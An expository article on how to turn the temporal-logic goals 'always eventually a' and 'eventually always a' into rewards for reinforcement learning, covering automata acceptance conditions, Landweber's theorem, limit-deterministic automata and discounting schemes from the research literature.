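# Rewarding "eventually always" and "always eventually": persistence and recurrence goals

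## Two long-run goals and what it means to reward them

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Some goals, though, have no natural end and no obvious reward for each step. A *recurrence goal* requires something to happen again and again, forever, such as a cleaning robot returning to its charger. A *persistence goal* requires something to become true and then stay true, such as a robot reaching a safe area and remaining there. A common claim is that persistence goals are harder to turn into reward than recurrence goals. Whether that is right depends first on what it means to turn a goal into reward, and then on how the reward works.

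### Writing the goals down

A *run* is the infinite sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. Labels mark what is true in each state, and one label, a, is enough here: "at the charger" for the cleaning robot, "inside the safe area" for the other. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that computer scientists first used to specify programs, supplies two operators. G a ("always a") holds at a step if a holds there and at every later step. F a ("eventually a") holds at a step if a holds there or at some later step. Nesting them gives the two goals:

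- GF a, recurrence: for every step i there is a step k ≥ i at which a holds.
- FG a, persistence: there is a step i such that a holds at every step k ≥ i.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) write three standard control tasks in this notation: balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a hilltop is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up.

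Four runs show how the goals differ. In each run, a marks a step at which a holds and n marks a step at which it fails.

| Run | GF a | FG a |
|---|---|---|
| n n n a a a a … (a forever after) | yes | yes |
| a n a n a n … (alternating forever) | yes | no |
| a a a n n n n … (n forever after) | no | no |
| a at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | yes | no |

In the last run the gap between failures keeps doubling, so the share of steps at which a fails shrinks towards zero. The run still violates FG a, because a fails infinitely often.

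Persistence implies recurrence. If a holds at every step from i onwards, then every step has a later step where a holds, so any run that satisfies FG a also satisfies GF a. The converse is false because the alternating run satisfies GF a but not FG a.

GF a is false exactly when a never occurs again after some step, which is FG ¬a. Likewise, FG a is false exactly when ¬a occurs infinitely often, which is GF ¬a. Each goal is thus the negation of the other with a swapped for ¬a. Whatever the agent does, its chance of satisfying FG a is one minus the chance that ¬a occurs infinitely often. An agent with the persistence goal FG a therefore has to minimise the chance that ¬a keeps recurring, while an agent with the recurrence goal GF a has to maximise the chance that a does, so relabelling the states does not turn a method for maximising recurrence into a method for persistence.

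In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) included both goals in a wider classification of requirements by how often a good thing has to occur. A safety property requires it always, a guarantee property at least once, a recurrence property infinitely many times, and a persistence property continuously from some point on. They proposed the classification partly because people who specify programs forget whole kinds of requirement. For example, if the only rule is that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time, a program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies it. Recurrence formulas typically express responsiveness (every request eventually gets an answer), and persistence formulas express stabilisation, with any delay allowed before the system settles.

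Recurrence and persistence are on the same level of the hierarchy, above safety and guarantee, and each contains both lower classes. For example, "a happens at least once" is equivalent to "infinitely often, a has already happened" and also to "from some point on, a has already happened". Neither of the two upper classes contains the other, and their overlap consists exactly of the Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties. Persistence is therefore no more complex than recurrence in this hierarchy, so if it is harder to reward, that must be for another reason.

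### What a finite stretch of a run can show

One step without a refutes G a for good. One step with a confirms F a for good. For GF a and FG a no finite stretch does either job: however a run has begun, continue it with a at every step and both goals hold, or continue it with n at every step and both fail. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, use the term *absolute liveness* for goals that no finite beginning can spoil. The formal condition is that putting any finite stretch in front of a satisfying run leaves a satisfying run. Both goals meet it, and both also survive the removal of any finite beginning. (The same dependence on the infinite future underlies a proof by Yang and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour for such goals from finitely many interactions with an unknown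 environment.)

The two goals do differ in what an observer can count during the run. GF a holds exactly when, for every number k, the run visits a at least k times. Manna and Pnueli use this decomposition into one condition per k in their topological account of the hierarchy. Each condition is met at a definite moment and stays met, so every visit to a is progress.

FG a decomposes the other way, into alternatives: a never fails after step 0, or never fails after step 1, or never fails after step 2, and so on. Any one of them would be enough. A finite stretch of a run cannot confirm any of them, but each failure of a rules some out. Even a thousand consecutive steps with a don't establish persistence, since the fourth run in the table contains unbroken stretches of a longer than any given length, yet a keeps failing. Only failures give definite information about persistence, and the goal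 is for their number to stop growing. A designer who wants to encourage persistence therefore has to reward steps whose value is still unknown or penalize failures.

### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual model of an environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, u, s′) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action u in state s. A labelling L specifies which states carry the label a. A *policy* picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state. An MDP and a policy together determine the probability that the run satisfies a given goal, and an optimal policy maximises that probability.

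An agent's long-run behaviour depends on the *end components* of the MDP, which are sets of states and actions in which the agent can remain forever while visiting every state in the set. Suppose the cleaning robot has two states, dock and floor, with a true at the dock, and in each state it can stay or move to the other. The dock with the action "stay" is an end component. So is the floor with "stay", and so is the pair of states with the two moves between them. Now suppose that each trip carries a 1 per cent risk of falling down a stairwell from which the robot cannot return. The pair of states with the two moves is no longer an end component, because the robot cannot keep making trips forever. Its chance of surviving 100 trips is about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

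With probability 1, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component. This standard fact reduces both goals to questions about where the agent can get to, and Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) base their rewards on it in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. For recurrence, the agent has to reach an end component that contains at least one a-state and keep circulating through it. For persistence, it has to reach an end component containing only a-states and stay there. In the robot's original model, without the stairwell, the dock alone and the dock-and-floor loop both satisfy recurrence, but only the dock alone satisfies persistence. A memoryless policy is enough for either goal: the agent heads for a suitable end component and, once inside, chooses at random among the actions that keep it there.

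A *Markov reward* is a number R(s, u, s′) that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. There are two common ways to combine the resulting rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … into one value. The *discounted reward* is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *average reward* is the long-run expected value of (r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t, using the lower limit if the average does not converge.

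Suppose the agent earns 1 at each step with a and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.5, the run a a a n n n …, which fails both goals, earns 1.75, and the run n n n a a a …, which satisfies both, earns 0.25. Discounting puts most of the weight on the opening steps, which don't affect whether a run satisfies either goal. Average reward ignores every finite beginning, as the goals do, but it measures how often a occurs. The fourth run in the table averages 1 because its failures become ever rarer, and a run that eventually has a at every step also averages 1. A run with a only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on averages 0, though it satisfies recurrence.

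### Three questions about a reward

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), a reward encodes a goal if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of the goal. This criterion doesn't specify what the designer may know about the environment or what the reward may depend on, and results that seem to contradict each other often differ on these two points.

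Alur and colleagues asked whether one fixed reward can work in every environment with the same states, actions and labels. The designer must choose it without knowing the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know either. They proved that no discounted reward can do this, even for F a. In their counterexample the agent never leaves the target state once it gets there, so the result also holds for GF a and FG a. Average reward does work for F a if it comes from a *reward machine*, a reward rule with a finite internal memory. The machine gives a reward of 0 until a first occurs and 1 at every step afterwards, so the average equals the probability of satisfying F a.

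For GF a they proved that no reward machine that depends on labels alone works in every MDP, even with average reward. Any such machine must give a higher average to "a forever" than to "a never", or an agent choosing between the two could choose wrongly. But if a occurs only once every m steps, the average sinks towards the level for "a never" as m grows, although the run still satisfies the goal. The agent can then prefer a gamble on "a forever" to the certainty of rare visits. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each a. One action leads to a forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end without a, while the other always leads to one visit every ten steps. The expected averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent gives up certain success for a 90 per cent chance.

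Alur and colleagues state the theorem only for recurrence, but reversing their construction gives a counterexample for persistence too. Suppose one action leads to a holding forever with probability 0.5 and to a dead end otherwise, while the other leads to a run in which a fails once every ten steps. The average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent picks the second action, which is certain to violate FG a. With rarer failures, the example works against any label-only machine. On this demanding reading, neither goal is easier to reward than the other.

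In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a related limit for discounted Markov rewards. They defined tasks as sets of acceptable policies or as orderings of behaviour. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

**Does the reward work once someone tunes a parameter to the environment?** This is a much weaker requirement, because each environment only needs some setting that works. With γ = 0.9, the two runs above that earned 1.75 and 0.25 earn 2.71 and 7.29, so the satisfying run now earns more. If the delay before a sets in grows from three steps to thirty, the satisfying run drops to about 0.42, below the other run's 2.71, and γ has to rise again. A high enough γ exists for any known delay, but no single γ works for all of them.

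Kazemi and colleagues prove a result of this type for average reward. Their agent can restart the automaton that tracks the goal, but receives a negative reward c each time it does. If c < −1/p, the memoryless policies with the highest average reward also maximise the probability of achieving the goal. Here p is a lower bound on the long-run frequency of restarts under a policy that keeps restarting forever. If such a policy might restart only once in a thousand steps, the guarantee requires a penalty of more than 1,000 per restart, compared with a reward of 1 for each good transition. Because p depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not have, in practice someone has to pick a large penalty without knowing whether it is large enough. Alur and colleagues make the same criticism of several earlier methods, whose correctness proofs show that a good parameter value exists but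 not how to compute it.

Some goals cannot be captured by a Markov reward, which uses no memory beyond the original state, even when the designer knows every transition probability. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that does this and a car that never visits both end up circling elsewhere forever, repeating the same transition, so any Markov reward gives them the same long-run average. A reward machine solves this by tracking whether the car has visited zero times, once or more than once. Abel and colleagues give a simpler example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No Markov reward makes all the policies that do this, and only those, optimal, because the right move in one square depends on the moves made in the others.

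Le and colleagues proved that, with memory allowed, every goal expressible in LTL, and every goal in a somewhat larger class, has a finite reward machine whose average reward encodes it without knowledge of the transition probabilities. This does not contradict Alur and colleagues' negative theorem for GF a, because that theorem concerns machines that depend only on labels, while Le and colleagues' machine also depends on the states and actions of the particular MDP.

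Unlike the petrol-station goal, recurrence and persistence don't depend on the past, so neither requires remembering it. The usual automaton for FG a still adds a state, which records a guess that a will hold from now on.

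## How an automaton recognises each goal

That guess comes from one particular rule for accepting runs, and persistence needs no guess under other rules. An automaton for a long-run goal is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time. With a single label there are two letters, a and n as before, and a *word* is an infinite sequence of letters. Each letter takes the automaton along a transition to its next state, and some transitions are marked. Acceptance depends on which marks keep recurring, not on a final state, because a word has no last letter. Under the *Büchi condition* the automaton accepts if it takes marked transitions infinitely often, and under the *co-Büchi condition* it accepts if it takes them only finitely often. An automaton is *deterministic* if the current state and the letter always fix the next state.

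### Recurrence under the Büchi condition

For GF a, one state is enough. It has two loops, one for each letter, and only the loop for a carries a mark. On the word a n a n a n … the automaton takes the marked loop at every other step, so it accepts. On a a a n n n … it takes the marked loop three times and never again, so it rejects. (Many papers mark states instead of transitions. The automaton then needs two states, one for "the last letter was a" and one for "the last letter was n", but automata of this kind recognise the same goals either way.)

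This automaton does not recognise FG a, because it accepts the alternating word. Requiring a longer run of a's before marking does not make it correct. Suppose the automaton counts consecutive a's, resets to zero at each n, and marks every a from the tenth in a row onwards. It now rejects the alternating word and accepts every word that satisfies FG a, but it also accepts the word that repeats ten a's and one n forever, which violates FG a. If the threshold is raised to a thousand, the automaton still wrongly accepts the word that repeats a thousand a's and one n forever.

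### Why no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises persistence

No cleverer way of placing the marks avoids this. Suppose that some deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the words that satisfy FG a. The word a a a … satisfies FG a, so the automaton takes a marked transition at some point, say within the first k₁ letters. Now put an n after those k₁ letters and continue with a forever. In the new word a fails only once, so it also satisfies FG a, and the automaton has to take another marked transition somewhere after the n, say within the next k₂ letters. Put a second n there, continue with a forever, and repeat the argument. Writing aᵏ for k copies of a, and k₁, k₂, k₃, … for the successive lengths, the result is the word

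a^k₁ n a^k₂ n a^k₃ n …

Because the automaton is deterministic, later letters don't change its path over a finite prefix. It therefore takes a marked transition in every block of a's, so it takes infinitely many and accepts the word. But n occurs infinitely often, so the word violates FG a, which contradicts the assumption.

For an automaton with m states, blocks of m a's are long enough. If the automaton reads only a's from any reachable state, it enters a cycle and crosses every transition in that cycle within m steps. The cycle must contain a mark, because a word that ends in a's forever satisfies FG a. So every block of m a's produces at least one mark, and the automaton wrongly accepts the word that endlessly repeats m a's followed by one n.

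The general proof doesn't use the number of states, so unlimited memory would not help. A rule could flag certain moments based only on the past and count a run as a success if it flags infinitely many. Any such rule that approves every run satisfying FG a also approves some run that violates FG a.

### Landweber's theorem

Landweber (1969) determined exactly which goals have this problem in *Decision Problems for ω-Automata*. His account uses topology, which can be followed by picturing a tree. Each infinite path through the tree is a word, and each branching point is a finite beginning of the words that pass through it. A set of words is *open* if it consists of all the paths that pass through at least one branching point in some collection. F a is open, since one a confirms it. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, which means every word outside the set has a finite beginning that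 rules it out. G a is closed, since one n refutes it.

Recurrence and persistence goals are one level above open and closed sets. A *G-delta* set is an intersection of countably many open sets, and an *F-sigma* set is a union of countably many closed sets. GF a is G-delta because it is the intersection, over all k, of the open sets "a holds at least k times". FG a is F-sigma because it is the union, over all i, of the closed sets "a never fails after step i".

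Landweber also gives a description of G-delta sets that is closer to how automata work. A set is G-delta exactly when there is a finite or infinite list of finite beginnings such that the set contains exactly the words with infinitely many beginnings on the list. For GF a, the list contains every beginning that ends in a. For a deterministic Büchi automaton, it contains the beginnings whose last letter takes the automaton along a marked transition, so every goal that such an automaton recognises is G-delta. FG a is not G-delta, which Landweber proves using the construction with the growing word, written with 0 and 1 instead of a and n.

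He also proved the converse for *ω-regular* goals, which are the goals that finite automata can recognise if they may use any of the standard acceptance conditions. These include every goal expressible in LTL. So an ω-regular goal has a deterministic Büchi automaton if and only if it is G-delta.

A mechanical test can determine whether a goal is G-delta. It uses a deterministic automaton that accepts or rejects according to the exact set of states it visits infinitely often. A cycle is accepting if repeating it forever leads to acceptance. The goal is G-delta if, whenever an accepting cycle shares a state with another cycle, repeating both forever also leads to acceptance. In the two-state automaton that remembers the last letter, FG a fails because staying in the a-state forever leads to acceptance, but repeatedly detouring through the n-state does not. GF a passes because every accepting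 cycle contains the a-state, and adding detours does not remove it.

### Marking the failures instead

The one-state automaton for recurrence can be changed to recognise persistence by moving the mark from the loop for a to the loop for n and replacing the Büchi condition with the co-Büchi condition. It then accepts exactly when n occurs finitely often, which is FG a. The automaton is deterministic and still has only one state.

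Parity and Rabin conditions are more general, and they also handle both goals with one state. A *parity condition* gives each transition a number and accepts if the highest number that recurs forever is odd. The letter a gets the number 1 for both goals, while n gets 2 for FG a and 0 for GF a. A *Rabin condition* consists of pairs of sets of transitions, one red and one green, and accepts if, for at least one pair, red transitions occur finitely often and green ones infinitely often. One pair is enough for each goal. In both cases a is green, while n is red for FG a and the red set is empty for GF a. Deterministic parity and Rabin automata recognise every ω-regular goal, as *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) points out, whereas deterministic Büchi automata recognise only some of them.

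| Acceptance condition | Deterministic automaton for GF a | Deterministic automaton for FG a |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi | one state | none |
| Co-Büchi | none | one state |
| Parity | one state | one state |
| Rabin | one state | one state |

Persistence therefore needs nondeterminism under the Büchi condition, but not under the other three. No deterministic co-Büchi automaton recognises the recurrence goal GF a. If one did, reading it as a Büchi automaton with the same marks would give a deterministic Büchi automaton for FG ¬a, which the proof above rules out.

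A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several transitions for the same state and letter, and it accepts a word if at least one possible path satisfies the acceptance condition. This lets a nondeterministic Büchi automaton recognise FG a. But nondeterministic co-Büchi automata recognise nothing that deterministic ones do not, a known result that *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz, 2022) contrasts with the Büchi case. So no co-Büchi automaton, deterministic or nondeterministic, recognises GF a.

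So the common belief that persistence is the awkward goal comes partly from the habit of starting with Büchi automata. They are convenient because a designer can reward a marked transition as a good event, and the Büchi condition contains no bad events to weigh against it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, chose Büchi automata after showing that earlier rewards based on Rabin pairs could teach an agent the wrong policy.

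### The automaton that guesses

Their method uses a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* (LDBA), which has only a restricted form of nondeterminism. Its states fall into an initial part and an accepting part. All marked transitions are in the accepting part, which is deterministic and has no way out. For FG a, the initial part is a single state, "wait". The accepting part consists of a state "committed" and a sink for failed guesses. (It is usual to leave the sink out of the drawing and call this a two-state automaton.)

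| State | On letter a | On letter n |
|---|---|---|
| wait | stay, or jump to committed | stay |
| committed | stay (marked) | go to the sink |
| sink | stay | stay |

The *jump* from "wait" to "committed" succeeds only if a holds at every step from then on. In the word n a n a a a …, for example, a holds at every step after the third. A jump on the first a puts the automaton in the sink one step later. After a jump on any later a, the automaton takes the marked loop forever. The automaton accepts the word because one successful path is enough. If n occurs infinitely often, every jump eventually leads to the sink, and a path that never jumps never takes a marked transition. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the words that satisfy FG a.

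Jumping late does no harm as long as the jump happens. But jumping early can trap the run in the sink, even though the goal can still be met after an early failure. The sink is part of the automaton and has no counterpart in the environment.

If an n sent the automaton from "committed" back to "wait" so that it could try again, the automaton would recognise "a holds twice in a row, infinitely often", which is a recurrence goal. On the sequence a a n a a n …, it could jump on the first a of each pair, take the marked loop on the second and return to "wait" on the n. It would take infinitely many marked transitions and accept, although a fails at every third step. Kazemi and colleagues do need a return path, because their learning method requires every state to stay reachable from every other, and a sink breaks this. They penalise each restart to prevent the agent from exploiting the path.

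To allow a limited number of retries, the automaton can use several copies of "wait" and "committed". A failure in one copy leads to "wait" in the next, and a failure in the last copy leads to the sink. Each retry adds two states. The automaton still recognises FG a exactly, because a path can only move forward through the copies and must settle in one of them to be accepted.

### Timing the jump against chance

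The automaton accepts if at least one path succeeds, and the right moment to jump may depend on letters it has not yet read. But an agent must decide when to jump without knowing those letters. In the *product* of the MDP and the automaton, each state pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, and the agent chooses when to jump as well as its ordinary actions.

The agent has a maximum probability of making the run satisfy the goal, and a maximum probability of making the product take marked transitions infinitely often when it must make every choice without seeing the future. The second cannot exceed the first, because every accepted run satisfies the goal. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) calls an automaton *good for MDPs* if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP.

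Suppose a robot's safe area has a doorway and an interior, and a holds in both. From the doorway, the robot enters the interior with probability 0.5 and slips back outside with probability 0.5. From outside it always returns to the doorway, and once in the interior it can stay there. The robot eventually gets in, so FG a has probability 1. If the agent jumps when the robot first reaches the doorway, then with probability 0.5 the robot slips outside and the automaton gets stuck in the sink, even though the robot later settles in the interior. If the agent waits until the robot is in the interior, the jump always succeeds. The agent needs the MDP state to decide when to jump, because the label is a in both places.

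Abu Radi and colleagues prove that the automaton for FG a is good for MDPs by turning this into a general strategy. (Their version swaps the letters and recognises "finitely many a's".) The agent follows a finite-memory policy that maximises the probability of FG a. Under this policy, a finite MDP becomes a finite Markov chain, which moves at random with no choices left to make. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. The agent stays in "wait" until then. If a holds in every state of the set, the agent jumps, and the jump cannot fail. If a fails in some state of the set, the agent never jumps, and the run is correctly rejected because a fails infinitely often. So the runs that satisfy FG a but are rejected have total probability zero.

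A shorter argument also shows why chance does so little harm. Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and the jump is planned for step i. The jump succeeds if a holds at every step from i onwards. As i grows, the probability of this rises towards the probability of FG a, so a late enough jump comes arbitrarily close to the best value. This remains true even if failure never becomes impossible. For example, suppose that from step 2 on, a fails at step j with probability 1/j², independently of earlier steps. Failures then stop eventually with probability 1, but the agent can never be sure that they have stopped. A jump planned for step i succeeds with probability (i − 1)/i, which is 0.9 for i = 10 and 0.99 for i = 100. This environment needs infinitely many states, because the probability of failure changes at every step. In a finite MDP, the agent can attain the best value by waiting until it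 is in an end component where it can keep a true, and jumping there.

These arguments show only that a good time to jump exists. Finding that time without knowing the transition probabilities is a separate problem for a learning agent.

Limit-determinism alone does not make an automaton good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a Büchi automaton that accepts every word over two letters but has to predict each letter before reading it. If a fair coin produces the letters, the goal has probability 1 because every word satisfies it, but the automaton accepts with probability 0. Even a single guess can lower the probability of acceptance. Suppose an automaton has to predict the second letter while reading the first, and then moves to a state with marked loops for both letters if the prediction is right, or to a sink if it is wrong. This automaton is limit-deterministic and accepts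 every word, but with a fair coin the agent's best probability of acceptance is 0.5 instead of 1. The guess for FG a is harmless because the agent can delay it until it has enough information, but here the agent has to guess before it sees the second letter.

The standard ways of constructing LDBAs do produce automata that are good for MDPs, and they cover every ω-regular goal. An automaton can also be good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic. The same paper constructs "slim" automata, which have at most two choices at each step and are good for MDPs, although most of them can still make choices after a marked transition. The reason for constructing them is that the jump in a standard LDBA for a complicated goal may offer a very large number of options, and a wrong choice cannot be undone.

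### Timing the jump against an adversary

Everything so far relies on the environment's probabilities not changing when the agent jumps. This holds in an MDP, where the agent plays against what the same paper calls "blind nature". An opponent who chooses the labels and can see the jump can make the automaton reject a word that it should accept. The opponent produces a at every step until the agent jumps, then a single n, and then a forever. This word satisfies FG a because it contains only one failure, but the n sends the automaton to the sink. If the agent never jumps, the word is a a a …, which also satisfies FG a, but the automaton never takes a marked transition.

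An automaton is *history-deterministic*, or *good for games*, if some rule can settle its choices from the letters read so far and still lead to acceptance on every word that satisfies the goal. No Büchi automaton for FG a has this property. Together, the automaton and such a rule would flag moments from the past alone, and the impossibility proof covers every method that does this. Abu Radi and colleagues state more generally that history-deterministic Büchi automata recognise only what deterministic ones do. They also prove that every history-deterministic automaton is good for MDPs. The converse is false, because the automaton for FG a is good for MDPs but not history-deterministic.

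A designer can therefore use the LDBA when the environment is random, but not when the environment may respond to the agent's guesses. The one-state co-Büchi automaton works in both cases because it is deterministic.

Guessing can still save states under the co-Büchi condition. *On Determinisation of Good-for-Games Automata* (Kuperberg and Skrzypczak, 2015) describes a family of goals about 2m parallel tracks. Each letter either rearranges the tracks or cuts the one in position 0, where a new track then begins. A word satisfies the goal if at least one track is never cut, no matter when it began. This resembles persistence with many candidates, so the automaton has to choose which track to follow. It follows one at a time, and whenever that track is cut, it takes a marked transition and chooses again. It can choose from the past alone by always taking the oldest track still intact. If some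 track is never cut, the older tracks that will be cut are all gone after a finite time, and from then on the automaton follows a track that survives forever.

This takes 2m + 1 states, while any deterministic co-Büchi automaton for the same goal needs at least 2ᵐ/(2m + 1). For m = 20, that is 41 states compared with more than 25,000. The saving is much smaller under the Büchi condition. Kuperberg and Skrzypczak show that every history-deterministic Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic one of at most quadratic size.

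## Paying for good states and charging for bad ones

Each goal has an obvious reward based on its one-state automaton: a positive reward whenever a holds for recurrence, and a negative reward whenever a fails for persistence. Neither reward involves a jump, because both automata are deterministic. Whether the rewards work depends on how the agent adds them up over a run.

### Four options

Suppose an agent makes a single choice, in a start state that does not count towards the run, among four options:

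- A: with probability 0.9, a holds forever. Otherwise a fails forever.
- B: a holds at 99 of every 100 steps.
- C: a holds at 1 of every 100 steps.
- D: a fails for the first 50 steps and then holds forever.

The example is invented for this comparison, and its figures, here and below, come from direct calculation, not from the papers. The last column gives the average reward if the agent earns 1 at each step with a and 0 otherwise.

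| Option | Probability of GF a | Probability of FG a | Average reward for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises average reward picks D when it has all four options, and D is right for both goals. With fewer options, the agent can go wrong. It picks B over A, although B is certain to violate persistence. It also picks A over C, giving up certain recurrence for a 90 per cent chance of it. The choice between A and C has the same form as the counterexample that Alur and colleagues used against label-only reward machines.

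Hahn and colleagues gave an earlier counterexample in the paper that replaced Rabin pairs with Büchi automata. In a small grid world, the agent has to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter the blue cell. One action in the starting cell meets this goal with certainty. The other doesn't guarantee success, and leads to one green cell with probability p and to a different green cell with probability 1 − p. Each marked transition earns 1 and everything else earns 0. When p is above 1/2, the policy with the highest average reward takes the second action, and so does the optimal policy for a discount factor close to 1. Badly chosen penalties cannot be the cause, because the goal has a deterministic Büchi automaton with no bad transitions. The optimal policy can fail because the reward depends on how often the agent makes marked transitions, while the goal only requires that it never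 stops making them.

Ordinary discounting again penalises a late start. With γ = 0.99 and rewards scaled so that a at every step is worth 1, D is worth 0.605 and A 0.9. The agent would therefore choose A over D for either goal.

### Why a charge changes nothing yet

Although persistence is about failures, penalizing them instead of rewarding successes does not fix the choice between A and B. Suppose the reward is 0 for a and −1 for ¬a, instead of 1 for a and 0 for ¬a. The reward at every step then falls by 1, so every policy's average reward falls by 1 and its discounted reward falls by 1/(1 − γ). B now averages −0.01 and A averages −0.1, so B is still ahead.

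A larger penalty does not help either. If r is the original reward of 1 or 0, then a reward of x for a and a penalty of y for ¬a give (x + y)r − y at each step. This is a positive multiple of r plus a constant, so it ranks all policies in the same order as r. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, B still has a higher average than A, at −9.01 compared with −99.1.

There is thus only one ranking, and it would have to be right for two goals that conflict. Between A and B, recurrence requires B and persistence requires A. Between A and C, recurrence requires C and persistence again requires A. Average reward puts B above A and A above C, so it gets one pair right for each goal and the other pair wrong. (A designer might well prefer B to A in practice, since B fails only one step in a hundred and A risks failing forever. But then FG a is not the goal the designer has in mind.)

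Payments and charges are equivalent because every run is infinitely long. If the agent's behaviour affects when a run ends, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step lowers the total reward of a long run more than that of a short one, so payments and charges can produce different rankings.

### Letting each good visit end the run

Hahn and colleagues fix this by making runs end. Their method is easiest to follow for recurrence, where each visit to a is a marked transition. After each marked transition, the run continues as usual with *continuation probability* ζ, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the run ends and the agent receives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so the expected total reward is the probability that the run ends.

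The construction adds a new state t that the agent cannot leave. Each marked transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and to each of its original destinations with ζ times the original probability. A learning agent can simulate this by tossing a biased coin after each marked transition, without knowing any transition probabilities.

With ζ = 0.99, each visit to a ends the run with probability 0.01, so the run ends after 100 visits on average. That takes about 101 steps in option B and about 10,000 in option C, but the delay doesn't change the reward. The chance of surviving k visits is ζᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so a run that would otherwise visit a infinitely often ends with probability 1, however far apart the visits are. B, C and D therefore each earn 1, and A earns 0.9. These rewards equal the probabilities of GF a for every ζ between 0 and 1.

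The match is exact because none of the four options visits a for a while and then stops. Suppose there were a fifth option, E, in which a holds for 50 steps and then fails forever. E never satisfies recurrence, but the run may end during those 50 steps, so its expected payment is 1 − ζ⁵⁰. With ζ = 0.95 this is 0.923, and an agent choosing between A and E would pick E. With ζ = 0.99 it is 0.395, and the agent would correctly pick A. The agent's choice changes at a ζ of about 0.955.

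Hahn and colleagues proved that a high enough ζ always exists. Under a memoryless policy, the MDP again becomes a Markov chain that eventually settles in a set of states and keeps revisiting them. If the set contains a marked transition, the run is bound to end with a reward of 1. If it contains none, the agent can receive the reward only before the chain settles. The only possible error is therefore to reward early visits in a run that would have failed.

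Let q be the policy's true probability of success, and let f be the expected number of marked transitions before the chain settles. A run with k of these early transitions ends during them with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is never more than k(1 − ζ). Averaging over runs gives

q ≤ expected payment ≤ q + (1 − ζ)f.

A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, and it is enough to compare these. Let δ be the gap between the best q and the next best, and let f_max be the largest f of any policy. If (1 − ζ)f_max is smaller than δ, every non-optimal policy gets a reward below the best q, and every optimal policy gets at least the best q, so maximising the reward also maximises the probability of success. The theorem covers every ω-regular goal, because the marked transitions can come from an LDBA.

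For the choice between A and E, f_max is 50 and δ is 0.9, so the proof requires a ζ above 0.982. This bound is safe but higher than necessary, since the true threshold is 0.955. But an agent cannot calculate the bound in advance, because f_max and δ both depend on the transition probabilities. Le and colleagues raise the same objection to discount-based translations in general.

### Discounting only at marked visits

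A practical weakness of the construction is that the reward comes late, especially when ζ is close to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, removed the delay by giving a reward of 1 at every marked transition, whether or not the run ends there. The expected total is the old expected reward divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With ζ = 0.99, the expected total is 90 for A, 100 for B, C and D, and 39.5 for E.

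The scheme also works without ending the run if the agent receives 1 for its first marked transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on, with no discounting in between. Each amount equals the chance that the run would still have been going when the agent reached that transition. Any run with infinitely many marked transitions earns 1 + ζ + ζ² + …, which is 1/(1 − ζ), however long the gaps. This is why C is no worse than B under the scheme, while ordinary discounting, which also shrinks rewards during the gaps, values C far below B.

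*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a closely related scheme with two discount factors. A marked state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B, which corresponds to ζ. An unmarked state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which must be so much closer to 1 that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The value of every policy then tends to its probability of success, and above some threshold for γ, an optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the goal. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) describes the limit for a single run, whose value is 1 if marked states recur forever, however infrequently, and 0 otherwise.

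Bozkurt and colleagues keep a slight discount at unmarked states because the learned values can otherwise stay wrong. They use *Q-learning*, a standard method that stores an estimate of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step. In a dead end with no marked states and no discounting, each correction depends only on estimates from within the dead end. If these all start at 1, they stay at 1, although the true value is 0. With γ below 1, every correction lowers them a little.

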